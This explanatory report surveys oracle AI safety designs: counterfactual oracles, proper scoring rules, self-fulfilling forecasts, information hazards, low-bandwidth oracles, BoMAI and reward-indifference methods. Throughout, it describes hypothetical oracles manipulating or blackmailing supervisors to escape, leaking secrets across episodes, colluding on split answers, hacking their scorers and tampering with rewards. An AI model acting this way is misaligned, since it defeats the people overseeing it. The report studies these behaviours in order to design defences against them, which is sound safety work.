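# Consequence-blind oracles and the screening of hazardous answers

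## Two ways an answer can do harm

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. A system far more intelligent than people would have great power to direct the future, and its goals might be flawed. This problem had proved harder than expected to solve in general, and *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined oracles as one approach to it. Restricting such a system to answering questions removes much of its power but keeps much of its usefulness, since diagnoses, proofs and forecasts are all answers.

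The usual way to enforce the restriction is confinement, or "boxing", in which engineers cut the system off from networks and devices and leave it a single output channel. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes for the sake of argument that the boxing is perfect, and points out that the system still affects the world through what it tells people. A skilled enough oracle might persuade its supervisors to give it more control. It might feign benevolence, offer bribes or threaten blackmail, or it might answer ordinary questions in ways that make its release more likely. The direct evidence mentioned in the paper is thin. It comes from informal role-playing games in which one person played the oracle and another the supervisor, and the "oracle" got out surprisingly often. These games suggest that conversation can defeat confinement, although both players were human.

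Armstrong and O'Rourke's main argument is a small decision model. After a question, the oracle picks one output from a list. Most outputs end the episode, but at least one, which they label *e*, eventually leads to the oracle's release. Release brings the highest reward available, and reward is the number the system acts to maximize, so the oracle picks *e*. They assume that an answer leading to release exists, that the oracle can find it, and that nothing brings more reward than release. They make these strong assumptions deliberately, reasoning that a design which stays safe under them will also be safe in easier cases.

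The argument depends most on the assumption that freedom brings the most reward, and the usual support for this is theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) summarises the reasoning that self-preservation and power help with almost any goal, so a sufficiently capable goal-directed system will tend to seek them. In this report, saying that an oracle has a "motive" means only that an answer earns it more reward because of the answer's effects.

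### Forecasts that make themselves true

An oracle can have a motive in this sense even with no prospect of escape. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it forecasts a rise and sell if it forecasts a fall, which moves prices in the forecast direction, so either forecast turns out correct. A forecast that remains correct after people react to it is called a self-consistent prediction, or fixed point.

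In a similar example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, a company would make a profit of 6 if the oracle published no forecast. If the oracle does publish one, investors and customers respond, and the actual profit is 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If the oracle forecasts 6, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so publishing the forecast makes it wrong. The self-consistent forecast *x* solves *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*, which gives 10.5. An oracle scored against the profit the company makes after publication does best by announcing 10.5, which raises the profit by 4.5.

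Only one forecast fulfils itself in that example, but matters get worse when several do. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. Write B for success and A for everything already known about the firm. A forecast *p* is self-consistent when P(B | A, answer = *p*) = *p*, that is, when announcing *p* makes the chance of success equal to *p*. For the start-up, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all self-consistent, though 0.8 only precariously.

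Scoring the oracle for accuracy does not favour the forecast that is best for the founder. Suppose the score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, with success counted as 1, failure as 0, and a lower score better. A self-consistent forecast *p* then has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.16 for the forecast of 0.8 and 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9, so the oracle scores equally well whether the firm probably thrives or probably fails. If the gloomy self-consistent forecast were 0.05 instead of 0.1, its expected score would fall to 0.0475, and the best-scoring answer would be the one that makes the firm most likely to fail. Rubi and Johannes extend this reasoning to an extreme case. An oracle that takes account of its own influence scores better by making the world more predictable, and the most predictable worlds may be ones in which people are dead or under something else's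 control. That case is speculative, but the start-up case requires only the arithmetic above and an oracle that considers how people will react when it chooses its answer.

Economists and sociologists encountered the underlying problem long before anyone proposed an AI oracle. As Heitzig recounts, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that correct public prediction of social events is impossible, because the public reacts to the prediction. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, and both lie between 0 and 1, the two must be equal for at least one forecast, and possibly for many.

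A forecast can also be self-fulfilling without any motive behind it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,305 people. Participants could take only Box B, or Box B together with Box A, which always held one dollar. They were told that an AI had predicted their choice and had put three dollars in Box B only if it predicted that they would leave Box A. In the fourth experiment, 201 people played five rounds, and the "AI" computed nothing. It always predicted one box for one group and two boxes for the other. Its accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, because people adapted to it. Part of that rise may be ordinary learning, since people in the second group found Box B empty every time and so had good reason to take both boxes. But in the first experiment, a single round with no feedback, 41 of 100 people gave up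 the sure dollar when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel determined what was in Box B.

An oracle's influence on people therefore doesn't show that it has a motive. Heitzig goes further and argues that people consult an oracle in order to be influenced, since they want to be informed and so act differently. On this view, the danger arises when several answers would be self-fulfilling, because a capable system could choose among them to bring about outcomes that suit it.

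### True answers in the wrong hands

Now suppose the oracle gains nothing from any reaction to its answers and answers truthfully. If someone asks how to make a virus more lethal, it explains correctly. The harm comes from what the reader does with the answer, and a correct answer is more dangerous than a wrong one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of danger an "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. The definition excludes harm done by falsehoods and by commands. A dictator who orders an invasion does harm by speaking, but the harm does not come from anything the listeners learn.

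Several of Bostrom's categories apply directly to a machine that answers questions. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard can come from a general idea without any details. The idea of using a fission reaction in a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes merely showing that something is possible makes others more likely to achieve it. An attention hazard can arise even from published facts, because an adversary must search among countless ways to do harm, and anyone who points to the potent ones shortens the search. Secrecy can also be risky, since an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. Bostrom catalogued such harms without weighing them against the benefits of knowledge. A hazard is therefore a reason to consider withholding information,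 but the case for releasing it may still be stronger.

A current example concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments, passwords and messages secret. On 5 December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement saying that their researchers, working separately, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier, US security agencies had disclosed the discoveries in outline, confirming that they affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted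 in Matishak and Martin, 2026).

The danger does not depend on the models' goals. The companies stress that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", but some people now know about them. The models were not strictly oracles, and people decided to withhold the methods, but the operators of any oracle good enough to find such a flaw would face the same decision. The case also shows how hard it is to withhold a truth completely. The methods are a data hazard and remain secret, but the announcement is itself a mild idea hazard, because anyone who reads it learns that such weaknesses exist, that people found them while testing AI models, and that the post-quantum standards are not the place to look for them. The announcement also gives defenders a reason to hurry. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027.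 They had expected the move to take several years.

Silence can also do harm. The day before the joint statement, Soghoian (2026) complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that officials had named no algorithms, that academic cryptographers were saying little, and that those who knew the details were, by Soghoian's understanding, sworn to secrecy. The public, security specialists and policymakers had to work from "breadcrumbs" that might not be accurate. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. If Goldwasser is right, withholding a method gives time for repairs but cannot keep the method secret permanently.

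### Two remedies that seem to conflict

When an oracle has a motive to manipulate its readers, the remedy is to remove that motive. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores its answer's effects when choosing the answer, and consequence-aware if it considers them. In the best-known design, the counterfactual oracle, the system earns reward for accuracy only in episodes where no human reads its answer. A consequence-blind oracle has no reason to manipulate its readers, because it gains nothing from their reactions. Consequence-blindness also resolves the stock-market puzzle, because an oracle that treats the rest of the world as fixed has only one correct forecast to give.

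An oracle's indifference to consequences does not stop people from using its true answers to do harm. If asked for the flaw in a widely used cipher, a consequence-blind oracle would give it as readily as a weather forecast. The remedy is a hazard filter, meaning any step that withholds an answer because releasing it is expected to cause harm. When the filter withholds an answer, the result is abstention, and the person who asked receives nothing. In December the filter was a human decision. Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening the safeguards on their models so that the models do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

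The two remedies seem to conflict, because an indifferent oracle ignores the effects of its answer, while a filter screens the answer for those effects. People could do all the screening themselves and leave the oracle indifferent. But if the oracle is much more capable than its operators, they may not recognise a dangerous answer, and the oracle may be the best available forecaster of the harm. Giving the oracle a stake in avoiding harm brings back the problem that indifference was meant to solve, since the oracle could then gain by steering its readers.

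An oracle can know what an answer would cause without gaining anything by causing it, so the conflict is less direct than it looks. Bengio and colleagues build on this distinction in their Scientist AI, which combines a predictor that has no stake in events with a check that can block its outputs. They separate honestly predicting the consequences of actions from making predictions in order to influence outcomes, and they want the predictor to forecast even the effects of its own released answers. In the start-up example, an oracle could report that announcing 0.1 would lead to 0.1 and announcing 0.9 would lead to 0.9, which would simply be knowledge about the founder and her investors. The oracle would be steering if it chose to announce one of the two because of the future it produces.

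Blindness can therefore mean two things, and only one lets the oracle help a filter screen its answers. Rubi and Johannes would prefer an oracle unaware of its own existence, arguing that a system which does not realise it can affect the world is easier to keep harmless. Such an oracle could not warn anyone about its own answers. An oracle that ignores consequences only when choosing its answer, as the definition requires, could still know what the answer would do. Whether training can reliably produce this second kind of oracle is in dispute. Rubi and Johannes write that nobody currently knows how to make full consequence-blindness likely, while Bengio and colleagues argue that a suitable training process would make a dangerous predictor improbable.

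Can an oracle that is indifferent to the effects of its answers be combined with a filter that withholds the hazardous ones, and under what conditions does the oracle stay indifferent?

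## The counterfactual oracle: rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong described the counterfactual oracle in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), an early version of the Armstrong and O'Rorke paper. This oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. The design does not change the oracle's goals, only when it receives reward.

As in the decision model described earlier, Armstrong assumes that the oracle aims to escape and can find a way to do it. Here, the way is an argument that would persuade Alice, who asks the questions, to let it out. Because a persuasive argument is hard to model, Armstrong replaces it with a secret key, K, and adds an eavesdropper, Eve, who sees whatever Alice sees. The oracle gets the maximum reward if Eve learns K. Alice doesn't know how long K is, and she needs useful answers that don't reveal it to Eve.

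An episode runs as follows:

1. Alice puts her question as a quantity F that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle settles on an answer, o, and the box stores it.
3. A random event called erasure, written E, either happens or doesn't. Alice keeps its probability low.
4. If erasure happens, the answer never leaves the box, and neither Alice nor Eve sees it. An automatic system waits until the value of F is known, compares it with the stored answer, pays out the score as reward and ends the episode.
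5. If erasure doesn't happen, the oracle immediately gets a reward of exactly zero and its episode ends. Only then does Alice read the answer.

Alice therefore reads only answers that earned nothing, and the answers that earn something stay in the box.

### Proper scoring rules

The automatic system needs a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a reward, and some natural formulas reward the wrong forecast. Suppose a firm has a 90% chance of making nothing and a 10% chance of making 100, so its expected profit is 10. If the penalty is the distance between forecast and outcome, the average penalty is 18 for a forecast of 10 (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90) but only 10 for a forecast of 0, so the forecaster does better by reporting 0 even when it believes the expected profit is 10. Squaring the distance fixes this, because the average penalty is then 900 for a forecast of 10 and 1,000 for a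 forecast of 0.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule for probability forecasts as proper if a forecaster whose real judgement is Q gets an expected score from reporting Q at least as high as from reporting any other forecast P. The rule is strictly proper if only Q achieves the highest expected score. Armstrong's oracle reports a single number, so a rule S(F, o) is proper for it if the rule's expected value is greatest when o = E(F), the expected value of F.

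Armstrong builds such rules from any strictly convex function *g*, meaning a curve that bends upwards everywhere:

S(F, o) = *g*(o) + (F − o) × *g*′(o)

This is the height at F of the line tangent to the curve at o. If *m* is the expected value of F, the expected score is the height of the same line at *m*, because the formula is linear in F. A tangent to an upward-bending curve lies below the curve except where it touches, so the line's height at *m* is greatest when it touches the curve at *m*, which means answering o = *m*. If *g*(o) = o², the rule becomes the squared-error penalty −(F − o)², plus a term F² that doesn't depend on the answer. According to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), Savage showed in 1971 that this family contains all the scoring rules that reward a forecaster for reporting the mean.

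The theory of honest scoring largely assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome, as *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out. Without that assumption, even a strictly proper rule can reward a false forecast. Suppose that announcing a forecast *p* makes a start-up's chance of success 0.5 + 0.9(*p* − 0.5). The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, and its average penalty under the squared-error rule is 0.25. If the oracle announces that success is certain, the real chance rises to 0.95 and the average penalty falls to 0.05. The best-scoring forecast is therefore false and strongly affects the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) gives the general result that, for every strictly proper rule, some ways of reacting to forecasts make the best-scoring report differ from the self-consistent one, even when exactly one self-consistent report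 exists.

### Why the best answer is the unread value

Erasure restores the missing assumption, because an answer that nobody sees can't change F. Let I_E be 1 if erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The oracle's reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

The expected reward for an answer o is the probability of erasure multiplied by the expected score given erasure. The probability of erasure is the same whatever the oracle answers, so it scales every answer's reward equally and has no bearing on which answer is best. An erasure rate of one in a hundred and a rate of one in a million both call for the same answer. Given erasure, the answer has no influence on F either, so E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every possible o. Since the scoring rule is proper, the best answer is

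o = E(F | E)

which is the expected value of F if nobody ever reads the answer.

An escape attempt only lowers this reward. Suppose the answer is erased in one episode in a hundred, the score is the negative squared error, and F averages 6 with a variance of 1 when the answer goes unread. An answer of 6 has an expected score of −1 after an erasure and a reward of 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is −0.01. To pass part of K to Eve, the oracle would have to send another number, and sending 16, for example, would lower its expected reward to −1.01. Eve might learn something from the 16, but she would see it only if it was not erased, and by then the episode would have closed with a reward of zero.

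*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this design as a diagram with two copies of the world, the actual one and a counterfactual one in which no one reads the answer. Only the counterfactual copy affects the reward. The oracle can still change the actual world, but those changes don't affect its reward, so it has no incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts.

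A reader of *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post announcing the design, objected that the oracle could answer K to every question. Alice would eventually read it, and the oracle would then get its maximum reward. Armstrong replied that the reward covers a single episode, which ends before Alice reads anything. When challenged on whether this just assumes that the AI will "play nice", Armstrong answered that people give the oracle its reward function, so in theory they can define it over one episode and train the oracle the same way.

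That reply covers the reward people define, but the derivation also requires the oracle to be myopic, meaning that it optimizes only the score on its current answer. Defining the reward that way can't guarantee that training will produce such an oracle. Armstrong acknowledges that the design offers no safety if the oracle gives later episodes full weight, because it can leak K a little at a time. For an oracle that gives them only slight weight, he suggests allowing fewer significant figures in the answer. If Alice permits only whole numbers, the oracle must move its forecast by at least 1 to signal anything, and the accuracy it loses now should outweigh what it stands to gain in later episodes.

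### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong tested the learning rule on a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. In each episode, the network forecast the profit of one of 26 fictional companies, chosen at random. When nobody saw the forecast, the profit came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 23 for company A, 22 for company B, and so on down to −2 for company Z. When people saw the forecast, the profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast, the rule described earlier. The network learned only from the erased episodes.

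A fully trained counterfactual oracle forecasts 6 for the company that would make 6 on average if nobody read the forecast. In an erased episode the company makes about 6, and the forecast is right. In a read episode it makes 7.8, as worked out earlier, and the forecast is too low by 1.8. Announcing the self-consistent 10.5 would have been correct, but the network never learns from an episode in which announcing 10.5 has any effect. Armstrong remarks that the oracle can never predict the final profit correctly once people know the prediction, unless the profit is 0. That is true of an oracle that announces the unread profit, but one that announced 1.75 times the unread profit would be right every time.

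With training, the error in the unread episodes kept falling, while the error in the read episodes stopped at a minimum. The size of that minimum follows from the rule. A network that had learned every company's average would miss the read profit by 30% of that average. Across the 26 companies, this gives a mean squared error of about 15, plus about 0.5 from random variation in profits. In unread episodes, the same network's mean squared error would be 1, all from random variation.

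Before training, the order was reversed, and the error was smaller in episodes where people read the forecast. An untrained network might forecast a profit of 0 for a company that would otherwise make 10. If nobody read the forecast, it would be wrong by 10. If people did, the low forecast would reduce the profit to 7, and the error would be only 7. Someone who judged the oracle by its published forecasts would therefore mistake self-fulfilment for accuracy.

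The experiment shows that learning from erased episodes alone leads to the unread value. The safety argument depends on the derivation, and the experiment doesn't test it because a network this small can't manipulate anyone and nothing in the simulation represents K.

### Which world the answer describes

The 1.8 error is a drawback of the design. Heitzig objects that the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false whenever someone reads the answer. If the outcome depends on what the person asking comes to believe, the forecast describes the wrong world. Armstrong concedes much the same in *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, warning that a counterfactual oracle's answer may not "mean anything real to us", since it concerns a world we don't live in.

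How much this matters depends on the question. If nobody's reaction can affect the outcome, as with tomorrow's weather, the outcome is the same whether or not anyone reads the answer. Sometimes, as in medicine, people need to know what would happen if nobody read the answer.

Doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat, and the treatment then changes the outcomes that the scores forecast. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors give it mainly to women with high scores. If statisticians later refit the score to the outcomes, the treated women will look safer than they were, and the new score will underestimate the danger for women like them. The paper proposes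 withholding the score for a random group of patients, treating them according to the best practice available without it, and refitting the score on that group alone. The result estimates the risk when nobody uses a score, which is the same quantity as E(F | E).

Anyone deciding whether to act, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient, needs to know what will happen without action. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, where doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. A self-consistent score might settle at about 30%, because that score would lead to a mild treatment that left the risk at 30%. The score would be accurate, but the patient would miss the stronger treatment that a 50% risk calls for. A founder who asks how her company will do after her investors have read the forecast needs a different prediction,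 one that includes the forecast's effect on them.

The medical version also involves a tradeoff. Patients in the withheld group go without the benefit of the score, but if the group is too small, the new score is inaccurate for everybody. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the combined harm from these two effects can grow as slowly as the two-thirds power of the population. At that rate, a population a thousand times larger has about a hundred times as much harm. Alice faces a similar choice, since each erasure deprives her of an answer, but too few erasures leave the oracle with little to learn from.

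### Conditions of use

**The scorer must be beyond the oracle's influence.** In an erased episode, only the scorer processes the answer outside the oracle, so if the answer could manipulate the scorer, the oracle would again have a motive to manipulate. Armstrong asks Alice to specify F carefully and fully, so that an automatic system can work out its value from a defined source. Alice could supply some of the values herself, but she would need great discipline to enter them dispassionately during an erasure without knowing what the oracle had predicted. One entry in the 2019 contest proposed asking the oracle to predict the best posts on a research forum over some future period, and scoring the prediction with a machine-learning model that measures how similar two texts are. Its author noted that the oracle might produce text that attacks the model, in which case a simpler measure would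 have to be used instead.

The question must have an answer that the scorer can check before the episode ends, but this still allows many kinds of question. F can be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value is the event's probability. Alice can ask many questions at once by adding up their scores, with the same erasure applying to all of them. She can also ask for the most likely value of some variable together with its probability. An honest answer has an expected score of *g*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of the value named, so if *g* is increasing, the oracle does best by naming the most likely value.

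Alice can also arrange for there to be something to check the answer against. In the contest post, Armstrong wants advice on which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The funders commit that, if they don't see the oracle's answer, they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare the results. They then ask the oracle to predict which team would beat its rivals most consistently. The comparison will probably never happen, but the answer is still good advice provided that a team that would do well in the comparison would also do well when funded on the oracle's advice.

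**Alice must not ask again after an erasure.** She has to wait until the value of F is known and the oracle has received its reward. In every other episode the oracle forecasts what would happen after an erasure, so if she would then ask again and read the second answer, the oracle is no longer forecasting a world in which its answers go unread. Other people's oracles can cause a similar problem. A commenter on Armstrong's announcement suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers would go unread too, which would let Alice ask again. Armstrong replied that if one erasure has probability ε, *n* in a row have probability εⁿ, and the oracle would be forecasting a world in which Alice had asked *n* times, got nothing, and was probably behaving strangely out of frustration. He thought it better to make erasure rarer and not ask again.

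**The oracle must learn only from erased episodes.** An oracle with no motive will still drift if it learns from published forecasts. Suppose each new forecast for the company that would make 6 copies the last published result. A forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, a forecast of 7.8 leads to 8.88, a forecast of 8.88 leads to 9.53, and the series climbs towards 10.5. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* finds that several standard learning procedures, including repeated retraining, repeated gradient descent and prediction markets, similarly end at or near a self-consistent forecast. When several forecasts are self-consistent, as in the founder's case, the starting point and the procedure determine which one people get.

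### The same design in machine learning

The oracle described so far receives a reward and acts to maximise it, but most current systems learn differently. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a 2019 post by Wei Dai, restates the design in terms of supervised learning, in which a program compares a model's output with a correct answer, called a label, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. The learning is online if it continues while people are using the model. An erasure then means that the current episode has been randomly selected for training. The model learns only from these few episodes, in which nobody uses its answer, and people use its answers in the rest.

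Dai also requires that the model have no influence on the label, a condition that machine-learning practice usually takes for granted. People may look at the question to produce the label, but they mustn't look at the model's output until the program has computed the difference between the output and the label. If these rules hold, the output can't affect its own label, so a self-confirming prediction can't form. Continued learning also lets the model adjust when the world changes, although Dai warns that a model built with the methods of the time might behave very badly, perhaps even malignly, while adjusting.

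In the comments, the researcher Alex Turner disputed the claim about routes. The program that computes the difference is a physical system, and Turner thought that making it hard to hack runs into the same problems as boxing. The reply was that a program measuring the distance between two stored items is a much smaller target than a human reader. Further discussion raised a harder problem. One model might minimise the real difference between output and label, while another might minimise whatever number the scoring program reports. The two behave identically in every episode where hacking is impossible, so nobody can tell them apart from the training scores.

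Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, reached nearly the same scheme by asking how people could supervise machines that make too many decisions to review. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, the system consults a person on each decision with a probability of perhaps 0.001%, and the person can take minutes or hours to reach a judgement. The system always acts on its prediction of what the person would say if consulted. One person could then oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day.

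The scheme's strength is that the system decides before a random draw determines whether the case becomes training data, as Christiano explains in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. A model that can't predict the draw can't behave differently when people will score it. Training cases and real cases therefore come from the same distribution. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because engineers usually collect the data before they deploy the model. Christiano concludes that a model that does well on the scored cases must also do well on the others.

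That guarantee is about averages, and it is weaker for rare events. If each episode has a 1% chance of being used for training, an answer that appears only once has a 99% chance of reaching its readers without being scored. This hardly matters for a forecaster that makes ordinary mistakes, but it matters a great deal when a single answer could do lasting damage, which is the case Armstrong's model was built to cover.

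Christiano also asked Armstrong whether the design needed a reward at all. Armstrong answered with a version for sequence predictors, systems such as modern language models that read a record of past observations and predict the next one. Sometimes the setup hides the prediction from everyone and adds a mark meaning "erased" to the record. The predictor must always forecast the next observation as if that mark had just appeared. If no information leaks out, the probabilities for the next observation after an erasure don't depend on the hidden prediction, so there is a single correct forecast.

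The predictor can also make its forecast without assuming the mark. For the company that would make 6 if left alone, the forecast with the mark is 6, and a self-consistent forecast without it is 10.5. The difference, 4.5, is how much publishing the forecast would change the company's profit, so Armstrong suggested comparing the two forecasts to estimate how manipulative a prediction could be.

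## Other ways to make an answerer indifferent

People never see some of the counterfactual oracle's answers, and the ones they do read describe a world in which nobody consulted it. Other designs avoid one or both of these drawbacks, but they differ in what they make the system indifferent to. An oracle can have a stake in the outcome it is forecasting, as when publishing a profit forecast of 10.5 causes a profit of 10.5. It can have a stake in later questions, because today's answer may influence what people ask tomorrow and how much reward the oracle then collects. It can also have a stake in the rest of the world, above all in its own release. A design may remove one of these stakes and leave the others.

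### A short list of allowed answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose its answer from a short list that people write in advance. At the extreme, the list contains only "yes" and "no", and neither word is likely to persuade anyone to release the system. For broader questions, the designers can estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow only shorter answers.

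This design removes the means of escape but not the motive. The oracle also keeps its stake in the outcome, because people read the answer before they score it. In one example, the oracle picks from a list of companies the one whose stock will do best over the next week. People trade on the answer and rank the companies a week later. Naming the company that finishes in place *r* of *n* earns (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1), which is 1 for first place and 0 for last.

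Suppose that company A would gain 5% if the oracle stayed silent, B would gain 4% and C would gain 1%, and that being named adds 3 percentage points. If the oracle names A, A gains 8% and wins. If it names B, B gains 7% and also wins. Both answers earn full reward, so the scoring doesn't favour A, which would have done best anyway. If being named adds only half a point, B reaches 4.5% and still loses to A, so only naming A earns full reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question of this second kind "top answer preserving", because the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it. They recommend such questions and warn against those in which naming an unlikely possibility can make it likely. Following this advice requires estimating how strongly people will react, which may be hard.

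Scoring after people have acted also has an advantage. To find the most promising research project on a list, funders can back both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. They can judge subjectively which project did better.

The length limit protects people from only one answer at a time. People might be confident that none of the 32 possible 5-bit messages is dangerous, where a bit is a single yes-or-no choice. They could then split a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits, by asking one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. But their confidence in the 32 short messages doesn't extend to the 1,024 pairs, and one of those pairs might persuade its reader to release both oracles. If people can't score either half until they have both, neither reward has been decided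 when they read the combined message, so each oracle does best by supplying its half of the dangerous pair. The argument assumes that two separate systems would settle on the same pair, which fits the paper's policy of assuming the worst about an oracle's abilities.

The remedy is for people to score the first half, give the oracle its reward and shut it down before asking the next oracle for the second half. This works when they can check half an answer without the other half. Like the counterfactual oracle, a single low-bandwidth oracle must be myopic, because four 5-bit answers together allow more than a million combinations.

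### Ending the episode before the door opens

A myopic oracle has no stake in later questions, but it can still have one in the outcome of its current answer. It would still announce 10.5 if people scored it on the profit after publication. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) combines myopia with a physical arrangement that makes myopia more effective.

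Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. When somebody presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent receives zero reward for any remaining steps. The next episode starts only when an operator begins it, with the door locked again.

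The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, and the operator can't leave until the agent has received all its rewards for the episode. A plan to gain power outside therefore can't raise the reward the agent is maximising. Cohen and colleagues argue that, without the room, a comparable agent would eventually try to take over the source of its reward and defend it against people.

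BoMAI can be given questions whose answers a machine can't check, because an operator can judge an argument or a research proposal on the spot. But the reward can't depend on anything that happens outside the box after the agent answers. If the agent forecasts next year's profit, its reward depends on what the operator thinks of the forecast today, so it has no stake in the profit itself. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may still seek power "bounded in scope to within the box". An answer that misleads the operator into giving a high score is rewarded as much as a good one.

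The agent must also learn how its reward works, and it can learn this wrongly. A computer stores rewards in memory, which people or machines can alter later. The agent could model its reward as the number the operator types or as the number the computer stores. Both models predict every reward perfectly until somebody tampers with the memory. An agent that used the second model would care about the outside world again, because it might trick the operator into starting something, after leaving the room, that changed the stored number.

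Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour models that treat the outside world as frozen during an episode. Each model is a program with two working memories, a fixed-length one available during an episode and an unlimited one available only between episodes. A program that predicts the reward by working out what the operator will do after leaving must do so within the fixed memory. A program that leaves the outside world until later needs less of it. Each model's starting weight shrinks by a constant factor for every extra unit of fixed memory it uses. If the factor is one half, a model that needs 20 more units than an otherwise similar one starts with about a millionth of its weight.

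Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a further assumption they test empirically, the agent will probably come to use a model in which changing the outside world has no effect on its reward. They also prove that it eventually gets at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions, and that it consults the mentor less and less.

These results concern the long run. For the period before the agent has learned enough, an earlier version of the work, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), has only informal arguments, such as that mentors could teach the agent early on that no reward follows once the door opens. The design is also far from practical, since the agent must weigh an enormous class of models that includes a true model of the whole world.

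A simpler kind of myopia limits how far ahead a system plans. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that acts indefinitely but always plans only *N* steps ahead. It never builds abilities that would become useful only after more than *N* steps, and a mistake in its goals about the distant future does no immediate harm. Anything that happens within *N* steps still matters to it, including the outcome of a forecast that people can check in that time. Cohen and colleagues' locked door excludes effects on the outside world no matter how soon they would occur.

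### Rewards that cancel a stake

Another approach adjusts the agent's reward, rather than its surroundings, so that the agent is indifferent to a particular event. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) develops several such methods for reward-maximising agents in general. The methods don't require people to understand the original reward in detail, and they should keep working when the agent is much more capable than the people controlling it.

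The paper's running example is a robot at a concert. At the entrance, it gives wristbands to visitors who are old enough to drink, and later it serves drinks at the bar. Half the visitors are adults, and a visitor's appearance correctly shows whether they are old enough two times in three. People check 1% of visitors, correct any mistake and deduct 1 point from the robot for it. The robot also loses 1 point when it asks a visitor for identification. At the bar, it earns 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. A robot that gives wristbands only to visitors who look adult averages about 0.50 points per visitor. One that gives a wristband to everybody averages 0.99, because every wristband lets it earn a point at the bar and people rarely check.

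One solution is a method the paper calls effective disbelief, which makes the agent act as if some event Z could never happen. Let I_Z be 1 if Z happens and 0 if it doesn't, let R be the ordinary reward, and let *c* be any constant. The agent receives

R′ = I_Z × *c* + (1 − I_Z) × R

If Z happens, the reward is *c* whatever the agent does, so it chooses the action that is best if Z doesn't happen. Someone who gets the same fixed sum whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, as if sure of tails. The method requires that the agent can't change the probability of Z.

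For the robot, let Z be the event that nobody checks the visitor. Only the 1% of visitors who are checked now count, and among them every false wristband brings a fine and no sale. Giving a wristband to someone who looks under age then earns 1 point a third of the time and loses 1 point two-thirds of the time, an average of −1/3, while refusing averages 0. The robot goes back to judging by appearance, although people check no more visitors than before.

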